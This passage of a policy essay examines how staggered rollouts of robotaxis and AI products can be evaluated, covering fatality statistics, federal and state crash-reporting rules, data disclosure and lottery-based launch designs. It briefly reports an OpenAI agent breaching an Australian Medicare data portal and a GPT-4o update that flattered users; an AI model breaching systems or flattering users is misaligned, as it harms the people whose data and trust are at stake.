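The "rule of three" gives a quick upper limit on the rate of an event that has not been observed. When the expected number of deaths, λ, is about 3, the chance of seeing none is 5 percent, because e^(−3) ≈ 0.05. After n miles without a death, the 95 percent upper limit on the death rate is therefore about 3/n. For 50 million miles, that limit is 6 deaths per 100 million miles, or 2.7 times the human rate, so the record was compatible with anything from a fleet that never kills anyone to one that deadly. To rule out the human rate, Waymo would have needed about 136 million miles without a fatal crash.

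Even that comparison is too favorable to Waymo, because so many of its crashes were on slow streets. Human drivers on the same streets would probably have had fewer than 1.1 fatal crashes.

Fatal crash rates are even harder to measure when the miles are divided between cities. Waymo had driven 8.6 million miles in Atlanta by June 2026, and human drivers would be expected to have about 0.2 fatal crashes over that distance. Even if Waymo had none, the upper limit on its fatal crash rate would be 16 times the human rate. Each new city adds information about ordinary crashes, but for years its own record provides almost no information about deaths.

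By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271 million driverless miles. Human drivers would be expected to have about six fatal crashes over that distance. Waymo's count is no longer zero, because a speeding Tesla hit a line of cars at a red light, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. The table gives the chance of so few fatal crashes at the human rate, and the highest rate compatible with each count at 95 percent confidence.

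| Fatal crashes in 271 million miles | Chance of this few or fewer at the human rate | Upper limit relative to the human rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.8% | 0.79 |
| 2 | 6% | 1.05 |
| 3 | 15% | 1.30 |

With one fatal crash, the evidence that Waymo is less deadly than human drivers would be fairly strong. A second would make the evidence inconclusive, even if another driver caused both, because the human figures count crashes regardless of fault. If Waymo's true fatal crash rate were 0.32 times the human rate, like its overall crash rate, it would need to drive about 420 million miles to have an 80 percent chance of showing that its rate is lower. These figures are approximate because the human rate leaves out freeways and dates from 2021 to 2024.

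Severe crashes can also end a rollout before anyone can calculate how often they happen. Teoh and colleagues point to two crashes that shut down entire programmes. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, and in 2023 a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path.

When companies close after a fatal crash, the surviving companies look safer than they are. Suppose ten equally dangerous fleets each planned to drive a distance over which 1.1 fatal crashes would be expected, and each closed after its first. About three would complete the distance without a fatal crash and still be operating. Researchers who studied only those three would conclude that robotaxis had never killed anyone.

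### Victims outside the launch region

Unlike cars, computer systems can harm people far from where they are deployed. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of the breach only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). An agent can reach an Australian server over the internet from another country, so postponing an Australian launch would do little to protect such a portal.

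Cross-border harm is a severe form of interference. Suppose countries A and B each have 100 data breaches a year, and a company releases an AI agent only in A. If people in A use it to attack computers everywhere and each country suffers 20 more breaches, both totals rise to 120. Difference-in-differences then gives an effect of zero, although the release caused 40 breaches. If B has weaker defences and suffers 30 of the 40 while A suffers 10, the estimate is 10 − 30 = −20, and the agent appears to prevent breaches.

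Influence campaigns make it difficult to decide which regions count as treated. The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) describes Russian operators who ran a front research centre in Latin America and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. Some of their claims spread widely enough for officials to deny them. A study that classified regions by official availability would count Russia as a comparison region, even though Russian operators were using ChatGPT to target people elsewhere.

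Researchers could instead sort countries by whether attackers there had access to the agent, but attackers hide their location. They could compare organisations that had fixed a known security flaw with those that had not, but this would measure the benefit of the fix rather than the effect of releasing the agent. They could include all the victims by comparing the whole world before and after the release, but without a comparison region, they couldn't separate the agent's effect from other changes in crime. For harms like these, investigating individual incidents will often reveal more than comparing regions.

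### Ten regions with the same model

If ten regions use the same model, they share its faults, so good results in all ten are not ten independent successes. Waymo's construction-zone recall covered thousands of cars because the problem was in the software they shared.

The benefit of extra regions depends on what triggers a fault. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a serious hidden fault, and that a faulty model has a 20 percent chance of visibly failing in any given region within a year. If the triggers are local, such as an unusual junction, ten regions provide ten separate chances to find the fault. A faulty model would have only an 11 percent chance of completing the year without a visible failure in any of them (0.8¹⁰), so a year with no visible failures reduces the probability of a fault from 10 percent to about 1 percent.

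The trigger could instead be something that reaches every region at once, such as a new method of attack. The model would then fail in all ten regions or in none. A faulty model has an 80 percent chance of going the year without failing, so a year without failures reduces the probability of a fault only to about 8 percent, the same as if the model had been released in only one region.

A regional rollout can't rule out a severe global failure. If ten regions go two years without a catastrophe, that amounts to 20 region-years, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.15 catastrophes per region per year, which is far too high to be reassuring. But if a catastrophe would strike every region together, there are only two years of evidence, and the upper limit rises to 1.5 a year.

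Some failures may also occur only when a model is widely used. If most of the world's banks relied on one model to decide when to sell, a single error could start a panic. A trial in a country with 2 percent of the world's banks would not reveal this risk, however long it lasted.

### Warnings from the first regions

Defenders of staggered rollouts can reply that severe failures often have milder and more common precursors. Human drivers in the insurance institute's data were involved in about 68 non-fatal injury crashes for every fatal one. If the same ratio applied to Waymo's cars, their 14 non-fatal injury crashes would imply about 0.2 expected fatal crashes, compared with 1.1 for human drivers. This is stronger evidence about deaths than the record of zero, because it uses 14 events instead of none.

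It assumes, however, that the ratio of deaths to injuries is the same for robotaxis as for human drivers. The ratio for robotaxis could be lower because they drive on slower streets. It could be higher if robotaxis sometimes fail in ways that people seldom do, as when the Cruise car dragged a pedestrian it had already hit.

A precursor can be useful without any ratio. When Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses in Austin and Atlanta, the danger to children was obvious before anyone could calculate a rate. Federal investigators have also opened an inquiry into a Waymo car that struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. Because all the cars run the same software, a correction that works in one city can protect children in the others. But corrections can fail, as one did in the November incident near Burlingame, which followed Waymo's construction-zone recall.

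Starting small also limits the damage from a fault that nobody foresaw. If a product has reached only 5 percent of its eventual users when the fault appears, the other 95 percent can avoid it. This argument is strong for robotaxis, which can hit only people near them. It is much weaker for an AI agent that can attack computers abroad, because a small launch limits how many people can misuse the agent, but their victims could still be anywhere in the world.

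## Who holds the data and what researchers can see

A fault in the first regions can serve as a warning to the rest only if someone records it and others can see the record. Researchers can compare regions using a table with six columns and one row per region per month, without access to private conversations or video from cars.

| Column | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Region | Researchers can't separate treated regions from comparison regions |
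| Date | Use before the official launch ends up in the "before" period |
| Software or model version | A better product looks like an effect that grows with time |
| Exposure | Ten crashes could come from 1 million miles or from 100 million |
| Outcome | There is nothing to compare |
| Reason for the launch order | Nobody can judge whether the regions would have followed parallel trends |

Most of this information exists for robotaxis, but it is split between companies, the federal government and the states. For chatbots, the companies hold nearly all the exposure data, while hospitals, schools and the police hold most of the outcome data.

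### Federal crash reports

American data on robotaxi crashes come from a standing order that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, first issued in 2021. It now names 106 companies, which must report certain crashes on public roads if an automated system was engaged during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. The order covers driverless cars and driver-assistance systems, which need a human's constant attention. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) relaxed the rules from 16 June 2025.

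| | Earlier rules | Since 16 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes that kill someone, send someone to hospital or hit a pedestrian or cyclist | Report within one day | Report within five days |
| Minor crashes of driverless cars | Report all of them monthly | Report monthly if damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the car was the only vehicle involved or struck something |
| Several companies responsible for the same car | Each one reports | Usually one reports |
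| A month without crashes | Company confirms that it had none | No report |

Fewer duplicates will save researchers work, but the new threshold creates a break in the data. If another driver bumps into a robotaxi and does little damage, the company no longer has to report it. The robotaxi was the striking vehicle in only 68 of the 736 incidents that Teoh and colleagues analysed, so reports per mile should fall after June 2025 even if the cars drive exactly as before. Anyone who compares all reports from a city that opened in 2024 with those from one that opened in 2026 could mistake the effect of the new rule for better driving. Counting only crashes with airbag deployments or deaths avoids the problem, because companies had to report those before and after the change.

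Injuries are reported less consistently. Suppose a human driver bumps into a waiting robotaxi, causing $500 of damage and leaving a passenger with a sore neck, but nobody goes to hospital. The order's wording does not require the company to report this crash. Waymo still describes every crash with an alleged injury as reportable, and it may well keep reporting them all. But if it or another company stopped, its reported injury rate would fall even if the actual rate stayed the same.

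The end of the monthly "no crashes" report creates a smaller problem because a month without records can now mean either that a company had no crashes to report or that it failed to report them.

Even the columns for region and date have gaps. NHTSA dropped the ZIP code from its form in June 2025 and restored it that September. Waymo adds the day and location of each crash to its own download because the public federal file lacks them.

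The data on software versions are weaker still. Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was operating within its design conditions, and the written account of the crash. Nearly all the accounts that Teoh and colleagues read had something blacked out, and some were blacked out completely. State governments can't see the withheld parts either, because federal law bars NHTSA from sharing them.

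Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, argued that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely be confidential. It also objected that companies have to report only the crashes they learn about. Ford learned of one fatal crash involving its BlueCruise driver-assistance system from a social media post two weeks later. NHTSA replied that a company must report a crash whatever the source of its information. This reply didn't address Consumer Reports' request that companies be required to look for crashes in the data their cars can already send. This gap matters more for privately owned cars than for robotaxis, whose operators normally monitor every crash.

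### The missing miles

The United States has no national requirement to report how far driverless cars travel. When NHTSA asked for comments on renewing the order in 2026, some commenters proposed adding mileage. NHTSA rejected the idea in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) and kept the order as it was. It explained that the order provides early warning of defects and is not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons between technologies. NHTSA can ask a company for mileage when it opens an investigation.

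This makes sense for NHTSA's purpose, because a single crash can reveal a defect. A robotaxi that drives into a closed lane has a problem whether the fleet has driven one million miles or fifty million. But without mileage, researchers can't use the same records to tell whether one city, company or year is safer than another. NHTSA expects about 5,400 reports of driverless crashes a year, and for most companies, outsiders won't be able to calculate crash rates from them. For instance, the insurance institute's data included 53 incidents involving Zoox, which could be a good or terrible record depending on how far its vehicles drove.

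NHTSA's other reason, the burden on companies, is less convincing. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* estimates two hours of work per crash report and 19,208 hours a year for the entire order. If each of the 67 companies expected to report driverless crashes spent two hours a month reporting its mileage, that would add about 1,600 hours a year, or 8 percent. At the agency's own labour costs, those extra hours would cost the whole industry about $200,000 a year. A breakdown by city would take longer to set up, but the June 2025 changes had already saved companies about 12,000 hours a year.

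Teoh and colleagues want companies to report mileage every month, by location and by operating mode. The mode matters because the number of crashes in each mode has to be divided by the miles driven in that mode. In 247 of their 736 incidents, a human driver was in the car. Suppose a company drives 9 million miles with safety drivers and 1 million without, and has ten crashes in each mode. Its combined rate is two crashes per million miles, but its driverless rate is ten per million.

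Their other proposals would make the crash records easier to use:

- one main record for each crash, with an identifier that links every robotaxi involved
- a ban on blacking out an entire account
- standard codes for damage and type of crash, and the injury scale that police already use
- a note of whether software, a person in the car or a remote operator was driving just before impact

With such a file, a researcher could calculate rates on the day of release, and three people would no longer have to read hundreds of accounts. The proposals would supply the exposure data and improve the outcome data, but they don't include the software version.

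Even with better robotaxi data, researchers would still lack good data on human drivers. The national crash databases cover either fatal crashes only or a sample that can't be broken down by state, so Teoh and colleagues had to combine records from three states with different rules. California's police records often lacked coordinates. Human mileage for each urban area is published once a year, so researchers would have no monthly human series to compare with a monthly robotaxi series.

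The next opportunity for changes is NHTSA's planned regulation to make crash reporting permanent. The current order runs for three years from its issue in April 2025.

### What Waymo chooses to publish

Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that voluntarily releases its driverless mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates*. One file it publishes lists the miles in each area, and another gives the federal report number of every crash in its analysis, so anyone can look up the original record. A third contains the human crash rates used for comparison, and a fourth breaks down both Waymo's miles and human miles by small map cells. Outsiders can therefore redo the company's calculations with different choices, which is how they can question its San Francisco figures.

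The mileage covers only five areas, although Waymo was carrying passengers in 15 cities by the autumn. The mileage also combines every software version used since the service began. Waymo argues that splitting the miles by version would leave too few crashes in each group, and that studies of older safety technology often pool different manufacturers' systems.

That argument was stronger when the fleet was small. Waymo has now had about 185 injury crashes. If five successive versions had 37 each, random error would leave each version's measured rate within about a third of its true value 19 times out of 20. A version with a true rate ratio of 0.18 would typically measure between 0.12 and 0.24. That is precise enough to detect whether one version had twice the crash rate of another, which a regulator would want to know when deciding whether to let a fleet expand. Waymo would only need to disclose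 labels such as A, B and C and the date each version reached each city, not how the software works.

More generally, voluntary disclosure is weak because a company with a bad record can publish nothing. If companies decide whether to publish after seeing their own figures, the public figures will come mostly from the safest ones. Waymo also chooses which outcomes to display. It no longer shows police-reported crash rates on its page, though to its credit it still includes them in its downloads.

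### State rules and bills in Congress

California adopted broader rules in April 2026 and is phasing them in. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists the data that companies must report, including mileage, collisions, system failures, hard braking and cars that get stuck. Companies must report mileage and stuck cars for commercial service as well as testing. Researchers studying the next power cut in San Francisco could therefore count the stalled robotaxis, which crash rates leave out.

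Hard braking is more common than crashing, so a study could detect a change in it with far fewer miles. California counts braking as hard when the car loses at least 3 metres per second of speed while braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a limit of 35 miles per hour or more. But the California DMV requires these reports only during testing, so the data end when paid passenger service begins. There is also no matching count for human drivers.

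The department also dropped the "disengagement" report, which companies filed whenever someone switched off the self-driving mode during a test. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explained that these reports included routine and precautionary interventions and so revealed little about safety. A company that told its test drivers to take over at the slightest doubt looked worse than one that told them to wait. Companies now report only takeovers by test drivers that were caused by a system failure. They must also send operational data monthly or quarterly, but researchers will benefit only if the department publishes it in enough detail.

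Several bills in Congress would set up national collection of mileage data. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in February 2026, would create a national repository for crash and mileage reports, according to PolicySoup's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that a House panel advanced the bill 12–11 that month, after its Democratic co-sponsor, Debbie Dingell, withdrew her support. Researchers could gain mileage data from all fifty states, but the bill would also limit what states and cities can regulate, so researchers could lose some of the data California has begun to collect.

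According to the Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin, a narrower proposal, the AV Safety Data Act, would require companies to report their miles on public roads, collisions that injure people and unplanned stoppages. Neither bill had become law by the summer. In June, the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) noted that the House committee responsible for vehicle safety had passed a package of vehicle legislation with no major provisions on automated vehicles. A separate transport bill contained some, but it dealt mainly with commercial vehicles.

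### Wikipedia's public counts

Wikimedia publishes monthly counts of search visits on a fixed schedule, and anyone can use them without explaining what they hope to find. Outsiders could therefore study AI Overviews without Google's help, and the public could see the estimated loss of visits fall from 15 percent to 5 percent.

The files still contain only part of the data researchers need. They give an article's language but not the reader's country. They also don't show who saw an AI Overview or when Google changed the rules for displaying one, though Google has both records.

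Wikimedia also withholds any monthly count below ten. This protects readers of obscure articles, and it did little harm to the study of AI Overviews. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan kept only articles with at least ten search visits in every month before the launch, which still left half a million pairs. When a later count was missing, they assumed ten visits for English articles and none for the others, which makes a loss harder to find. Other assumptions gave nearly identical results.

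The same threshold would be a bigger problem for a study of a rare harm. Suppose a state has 50,000 teenage chatbot users, and one in 10,000 goes to hospital each month after a conversation about self-harm. The monthly count would be about five, so the threshold would hide it every time. Publishing the count every three months would give about 15, enough to pass the threshold, but the dates would be less precise. Counts from neighbouring states could also be combined, but only if the states have the same chatbot rules.

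### What chatbot companies publish by region

Chatbot companies publish some figures on where people use their products. Anthropic's Economic Index began reporting use of the company's chatbot, Claude, by country and US state in September 2025, and the company released the underlying data. Each early report sampled conversations from about one week and gave each place's share of the sample. These shares are enough to show that use grew faster in Ohio than in Texas, but not how much it grew in either state.

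Microsoft's AI Diffusion reports estimate the share of working-age people in each country who use AI, but they combine different companies' products. OpenAI's 2025 study *How People Use ChatGPT* grouped countries by income to compare growth, and these groups are too broad for studying a launch or a ban in one country.

Occasional snapshots like these help describe who uses AI, but they are much less useful for a natural experiment, which needs data from the months before and after a change. Two snapshots six months apart could have missed Italy's four-week ban entirely. A monthly count of active users by country, going back to each product's launch, would show how many Italians kept using ChatGPT during the ban, which studies of the ban could not determine, and would reveal nothing about any individual.

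Launch dates are easier to recover, because companies announce them and archived web pages preserve old lists of supported countries. It is harder to tell which version of a model people were using. In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, then withdrew it within days, and the model's name in the menu never changed. Companies also test changes on some users first. Change.org's researchers knew that the site had tested its petition tool for 26 weeks, but even they didn't know which users had it.

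### Legal routes to the data

Researchers' strongest legal right to data is in Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act. It lets researchers vetted by a national regulator request unpublished data from online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as "very large". The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to public health or elections.

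Google Search is a designated service, so the law should cover AI Overviews. A stand-alone chatbot is a harder case because, however many people use it, the Commission can designate it only if it counts as a platform or search engine. A study of a delayed European launch would also need figures from places where the product arrived earlier, but researchers' right to data concerns risks inside the EU.

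Other laws require incident reports. The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. SB 53 exempts the California reports from requests under the state's public records law, but from 2027 the state office is to publish an anonymised annual summary.

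Such reports should help officials respond to a dangerous failure, but they suit regional comparisons even less than NHTSA's crash records do. They don't record how much people used the AI systems. SB 53 also sets a high bar for what counts as an incident, so most of the harms in a study of teenagers or fraud victims would never appear. Even if they did, a yearly summary without regions or months couldn't be matched to a launch.

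### Privacy, trade secrets and who chooses

Companies have reasons to withhold data. People tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and crimes, and a conversation can still identify its author after names are removed. A map of every robotaxi trip could show who visits a clinic. These are reasons not to release individual records, which the table doesn't contain. Most regional studies need only monthly totals, with small counts withheld.

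Some questions need individual records, such as whether the teenagers who used a chatbot most were the ones who later went to hospital. Researchers can study these in a secure environment, where they run their analysis on the data holder's or a third party's computers and take away only results that someone has checked. OpenAI used a similar arrangement in its 2025 study to link ChatGPT use to people's occupations in aggregate. A secure environment protects privacy well, but it costs more, and whoever runs it can decide which researchers can use it.

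Trade secrecy is a stronger objection to releasing some columns than others. A rival could learn something from a robotaxi company's miles by street and hour, or from a chatbot's growth in a new market. It would learn much less from city totals published six months late, and that delay hardly matters to a study of the previous two years. Article 40 similarly lets a company that cites trade secrets ask the regulator to amend a request, but the company must propose another way of providing the data.

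Selective release is the hardest problem, because accurate data can still mislead when a company chooses which parts to share. Anderson and Davis could study ride-hailing by neighbourhood only because Uber supplied the trip counts, and Uber staff decided which data to provide. The data left out New York, which may have made the national result look better, whether or not Uber intended that.

A fixed schedule takes that choice away. If a company has to publish the same columns for every region each month, starting before the launch, it can't wait to see the results or leave out a city with awkward results. The company should also record its reason for the launch order before the launch, which takes almost no effort. A dated note explaining why San Diego comes before Sacramento is far more useful than an explanation given two years later, when everyone knows how both cities turned out.

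## Could regulators plan rollouts in order to learn?

If a coin toss had decided whether Waymo opened San Diego or Sacramento first, nobody would need a note explaining the choice, because nothing about the cities could have influenced it. Two cities are too few to learn much from, but a regulator could randomly order the rollout across twelve cities or fifty.

### Four ways to plan the order

In a stepped-wedge trial, every region eventually gets the system, in an order drawn at random. For robotaxis, the regulator would take five steps:

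1. List the cities that have passed the same safety checks and where the operator is ready to start.
2. Publish the launch dates, the outcome and the method of analysis.
3. Draw each city's place in the order by public lottery.
4. Collect the same data from every city, starting well before the first launch.
5. In each period, compare the cities that have the service with those still waiting.

The first step needs the most care, because if the operator has not finished mapping a city that the lottery puts first, the launch will be delayed and the order will depend on the operator's readiness rather than the lottery.

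A lottery removes the need to assume parallel trends, which is the weakest part of most studies in this field. Roth and Sant'Anna (2021), in *Efficient Estimation for Staggered Rollout Designs*, point out that random timing is a stronger condition than parallel trends, but one that an experimenter can guarantee. A lottery also makes the placebo ranking described earlier fair, since every order was equally likely. It does not prevent interference or anticipation. For example, a transit agency that knows its city's launch date can still cut its night buses early.

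With only a few cities, a lottery can produce an unlucky draw, such as one that puts all the snowy cities last. The regulator can prevent this by matching cities in pairs with similar weather, size and crash records, then tossing a coin to decide which city in each pair goes first. But pairing leaves fewer possible draws. Six pairs allow only 64, so a test for effects in either direction can't give a p-value below about 3 percent.

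The regulator could also randomise service zones within one city. This would provide dozens of zones to compare that share weather, a police force and news. But robotaxis drive through zones where they aren't allowed to pick anyone up, and they can push other traffic across the boundary. If crashes fall by 10 in the service zones and rise by 10 in the neighbouring ones, the comparison gives an estimated effect of −20, although the city's total hasn't changed. Using large zones with unmeasured strips between them reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

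To measure slow effects, regulators would need to keep the system out of some regions for a year or two after the others have it. If a lottery had kept fifty colleges waiting for Facebook until 2007, researchers using the newer methods could have tracked its effect on mental health for years instead of two semesters. Holding back only one region is not enough, because anything unusual that happens there would distort every estimate, as Australia's referendum could have done in the petition study.

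### How many cities should start at once

*Optimal Experimental Design for Staggered Rollouts* (Xiong, Athey and colleagues, 2019) works out which launch schedule gives the most precise estimate. In one example, a ride-hailing company wants to test a new feature for drivers and randomises by city because drivers in the same city compete for fares.

Outcomes vary both from month to month and from city to city, so the best schedule lies between two extremes. One gives half the cities the system for the whole study, which would be best if outcomes varied only by month. The other switches every city on halfway through, which would be best if they varied only by city. When the effect appears at once and stays constant, the share of cities with the system should rise by the same amount each period. In a three-period study, that amount is a third of all the cities.

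When the effect takes several periods to develop, the best schedule starts slowly, speeds up and slows down again. Roughly, this is because a launch near either end of the study leaves too few periods before or after it to measure the effect. Xiong and colleagues derive this schedule only from the goal of a precise estimate, but a slow start also suits a cautious regulator. They recommend the same schedule within each group of similar cities.

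Random timing can also make the analysis itself more precise. Consider estimates of the form

effect = (gap after launch) − β × (gap before launch)

where "gap" means the average in the early cities minus the average in the late ones. Difference-in-differences sets β to 1. But if a lottery decided the order, the gap before launch is zero on average, so any value of β gives the right answer on average. The researcher can therefore choose the one with the least noise.

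If the outcome has the same variance in both periods and a correlation of ρ between them, the variance of the estimate is proportional to 1 + β² − 2βρ, which is smallest when β equals ρ. With a correlation of 0.5, ordinary difference-in-differences (β = 1) is no more precise than ignoring the earlier data (β = 0). Setting β to 0.5 cuts the variance by a quarter, as much as adding a third more cities would.

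Roth and Sant'Anna applied a version of this to a training programme for 5,537 Chicago police officers, who started on randomly assigned dates. Their standard errors were 1.4 to 8.4 times smaller than those from Callaway and Sant'Anna's method. They could rule out a fall in complaints of more than 13 percent, whereas the earlier analysis could rule out only a fall of more than 33 percent.

A trial with twelve cities would gain less, because the researcher has to estimate β from the data and twelve cities are too few to estimate it precisely. The method is also risky if the lottery was not truly random. If the early cities always have 100 more crashes than the late ones, difference-in-differences removes the whole gap, but adjusting with β = 0.5 leaves 50 crashes that look like an effect of the rollout.

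### Twelve cities in three waves

Suppose a regulator has twelve cities ready for robotaxis and wants to know whether the cars delay ambulances. Twelve cities are too few to detect a new fleet's effect on crash totals, but ambulance services log every call. The main outcome is the average response time to emergency calls inside the planned service area, whether or not a robotaxi was nearby.

The regulator sorts the cities into four groups of three similar ones, and a lottery within each group decides which city goes first, second and third. The lotteries can produce 6⁴, or 1,296, different rollout orders, so the p-value can be as low as about 0.1 percent.

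| | Months 1–6 | Months 7–12 | Months 13–18 | From month 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave 1 (four cities) | Waiting | Robotaxis | Robotaxis | Robotaxis |
| Wave 2 (four cities) | Waiting | Waiting | Robotaxis | Robotaxis |
| Wave 3 (four cities) | Waiting | Waiting | Waiting | Robotaxis |

The waves are six months apart, and the analysis leaves out the first month after each launch because the fleet is still growing. The comparison ends in month 19, when no city is left without robotaxis. Over the first 18 months, the share of cities with the service goes from none to a third to two thirds, which is the steady rise that Xiong and colleagues recommend.

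The results might look like this, in seconds:

| Average response time | Months 1–6 | Months 7–12 | Months 13–18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wave 1 | 480 | 498 | 505 |
| Wave 2 | 480 | 486 | 501 |
| Wave 3 | 480 | 486 | 493 |

In wave 1 the time rose by 18 seconds after the launch, while in the eight waiting cities it rose by 6, so the first estimate is a delay of 12 seconds. In wave 2 it rose by 15 seconds, while in wave 3 it rose by 7, so the second estimate is 8 seconds. The average of the two is a delay of 10 seconds in the first six months of service.

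If unrelated events typically shift a city's six-month average by 3 percent, or about 14 seconds, the standard error of the 10-second estimate is also about 10 seconds. The trial has therefore ruled out an average delay of more than about half a minute, but robotaxis may have caused no delay at all. The trial had an 80 percent chance of detecting a delay of 27 seconds. With a single pair of cities, the delay would have to be about 80 seconds for the same chance of detection.

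The regulator has to publish the stopping rule before the first launch. In this example, it postpones wave 2 if the first estimate exceeds 30 seconds. If there were no true delay, chance would trigger the rule less than 1 percent of the time, while a true delay of 40 seconds would trigger it about four times in five. Under a second rule, one confirmed case of a plain hazard, such as driving past a stopped school bus, pauses the service in every city until the operator has fixed the fault. The regulator also promises not to bring later waves forward if the early results look good.

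Any rule of this kind biases the estimates. If the true delay is 20 seconds, the 30-second rule will postpone about one rollout in five, and those rollouts will have an average estimated delay of 37 seconds. Continuing to measure response times in the four wave 1 cities would correct about half of this 17-second overestimate, and the rest would remain because the new estimate uses the same baseline.

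Xiong and colleagues avoid the bias by stopping when the estimate is precise enough, whatever its size. They also split the units at random into three sets. They use data from one set to adjust the speed of the rollout, from another to decide when to stop, and from the third to calculate the margin of error. All three contribute to the final estimate of the effect. In their tests on real data, their designs cut the cost of an experiment by more than half compared with fixed ones. But the method needs many units, and a regulator with twelve cities has too few to split three ways. A regulator who sees people being hurt also couldn't wait for a precise estimate. It would be better to stop because of the harm and report that the estimate is probably exaggerated.

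### Lotteries that governments and companies have held

Mexico held the best-known lottery of this kind. In the late 1990s, its PROGRESA programme began paying poor rural families to send their children to school and attend health clinics. The government could not reach every eligible village at once. Among 506 villages chosen for an evaluation, it drew 320 at random to start in 1998 and made the other 186 wait until the end of 1999. Researchers could then show that the payments raised school enrolment, particularly among girls of secondary-school age.

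Some villages had to wait in any case, so the lottery treated them no worse than another fair system would have. The same is true of cities waiting for an operator that can open only four in six months. PROGRESA also had the usual limitation of a stepped-wedge trial. After 1999, researchers could compare only villages that had received payments for different lengths of time.

Financial regulators have tried something similar with companies. From 2005 to 2007, the US Securities and Exchange Commission lifted a restriction on short selling (betting that a share price will fall) for about a thousand large stocks. It chose every third stock from a list ranked by trading volume, which is nearly as good as choosing at random. In 2007 it abolished the restriction for all stocks.

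A company staggered the introduction of an AI tool that suggests replies to its customer-service chat agents. The first agents got the tool in January 2021, and all of them had it by the end of November. According to *Web Appendices for Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats*, agents answered faster and customers' mood during conversations improved. Both effects appeared immediately and stayed about the same over the following month, so the older two-way fixed effects regression gave similar results to a newer method. The effects may have been stable partly because the supplier did not update its model during the study, whereas robotaxi software changes far more often.

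To check that the dates were random, the researchers tested whether any of five characteristics of the agents predicted when they got the tool. None was a statistically significant predictor. But agents who worked only on chats got it about 29 days earlier than those who also did other work, with an interval from 62 days earlier to 5 days later, so the test is weak evidence that the order was random. A regulator could remove this doubt by drawing the order at random in public and keeping the record.

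Where regulators can't assign rollout dates by lottery, the timing may still be close to random among places that all eventually got the system. Roth and Sant'Anna cite a study of American social security offices in which local characteristics predicted which offices closed but not when. The same could be true of robotaxis if the operator picks sunny cities but permits arrive in no particular order.

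### What existing staged permits can teach

Several regulators already release AI systems in stages. They do so to limit harm, and they have mostly not planned any comparison.

California makes a robotaxi company test with a safety driver first, then with nobody at the wheel, before it may carry the public. Each stage can expose faults before more people face them. But crash rates from different stages are hard to compare, because the company usually changes the streets, hours and software along with the driver. The company also decides when and where to apply for the next stage. The regulator's decisions on San Diego and Sacramento show that it would be easy to add a lottery for which city goes first, since both were ready on paper at the same time.

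Utah began a pilot on 5 October 2026 in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes three stages of physician oversight. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. The system can choose only from a short list of creams and gels, which makes serious harm unlikely.

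The first stage should reveal common mistakes but could miss rare ones. A mistake that affects one patient in 200 has a 61 percent chance of not occurring among the first 100 patients and an 8 percent chance of not occurring among the first 500. If 500 patients are treated without a serious error, the upper limit on the error rate is still 0.6 percent by the rule of three.

The review stages also lack a comparison group. They show how often a physician disagrees with the AI, but physicians disagree with one another too. Utah could learn more by mixing in prescriptions from human doctors and hiding who wrote each one. To find out whether patients' skin improves, it could use a lottery to offer willing applicants either the AI or a video appointment.

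The EU's AI Act lets companies test certain high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, on real people before the systems go on the market. The company must submit a plan to the national authority, obtain the participants' informed consent, and be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. A test may last up to six months and be extended once for up to six more. The rules allow a comparison group but don't require one. An employer could have the software rank half of its applications, chosen at random, and have recruiters rank the rest.

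| Staged permission | What it can show | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| California's robotaxi permits | Faults that appear on public roads | None planned, though cities still waiting could serve |
| Utah's prescribing pilot | How often a physician rejects the AI's choice | None |
| Real-world tests under the EU's AI Act | Errors among people who agreed to take part | Optional |

### The cost of waiting and the need for consent

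People who want faster launches argue that waiting leads to more deaths if the system is safer than what it replaces. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) summarises a model by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves. In one scenario, self-driving cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver, and become about 90 percent safer by 2035. They save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In the other scenario, regulators wait until 2040 for nearly perfect cars, which save 580,000 lives by 2070.

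Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios, and in all of them the early launch saved more lives in the long run. The key assumption is that the cars improve by driving on public roads, so a delay also postpones the improvement. RAND discloses that Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of a self-driving company, and says he had no influence on the report. Kalra did not recommend launching at the first sign of an advantage, because a backlash after a bad crash could halt the industry. She put the right moment "somewhere in between".

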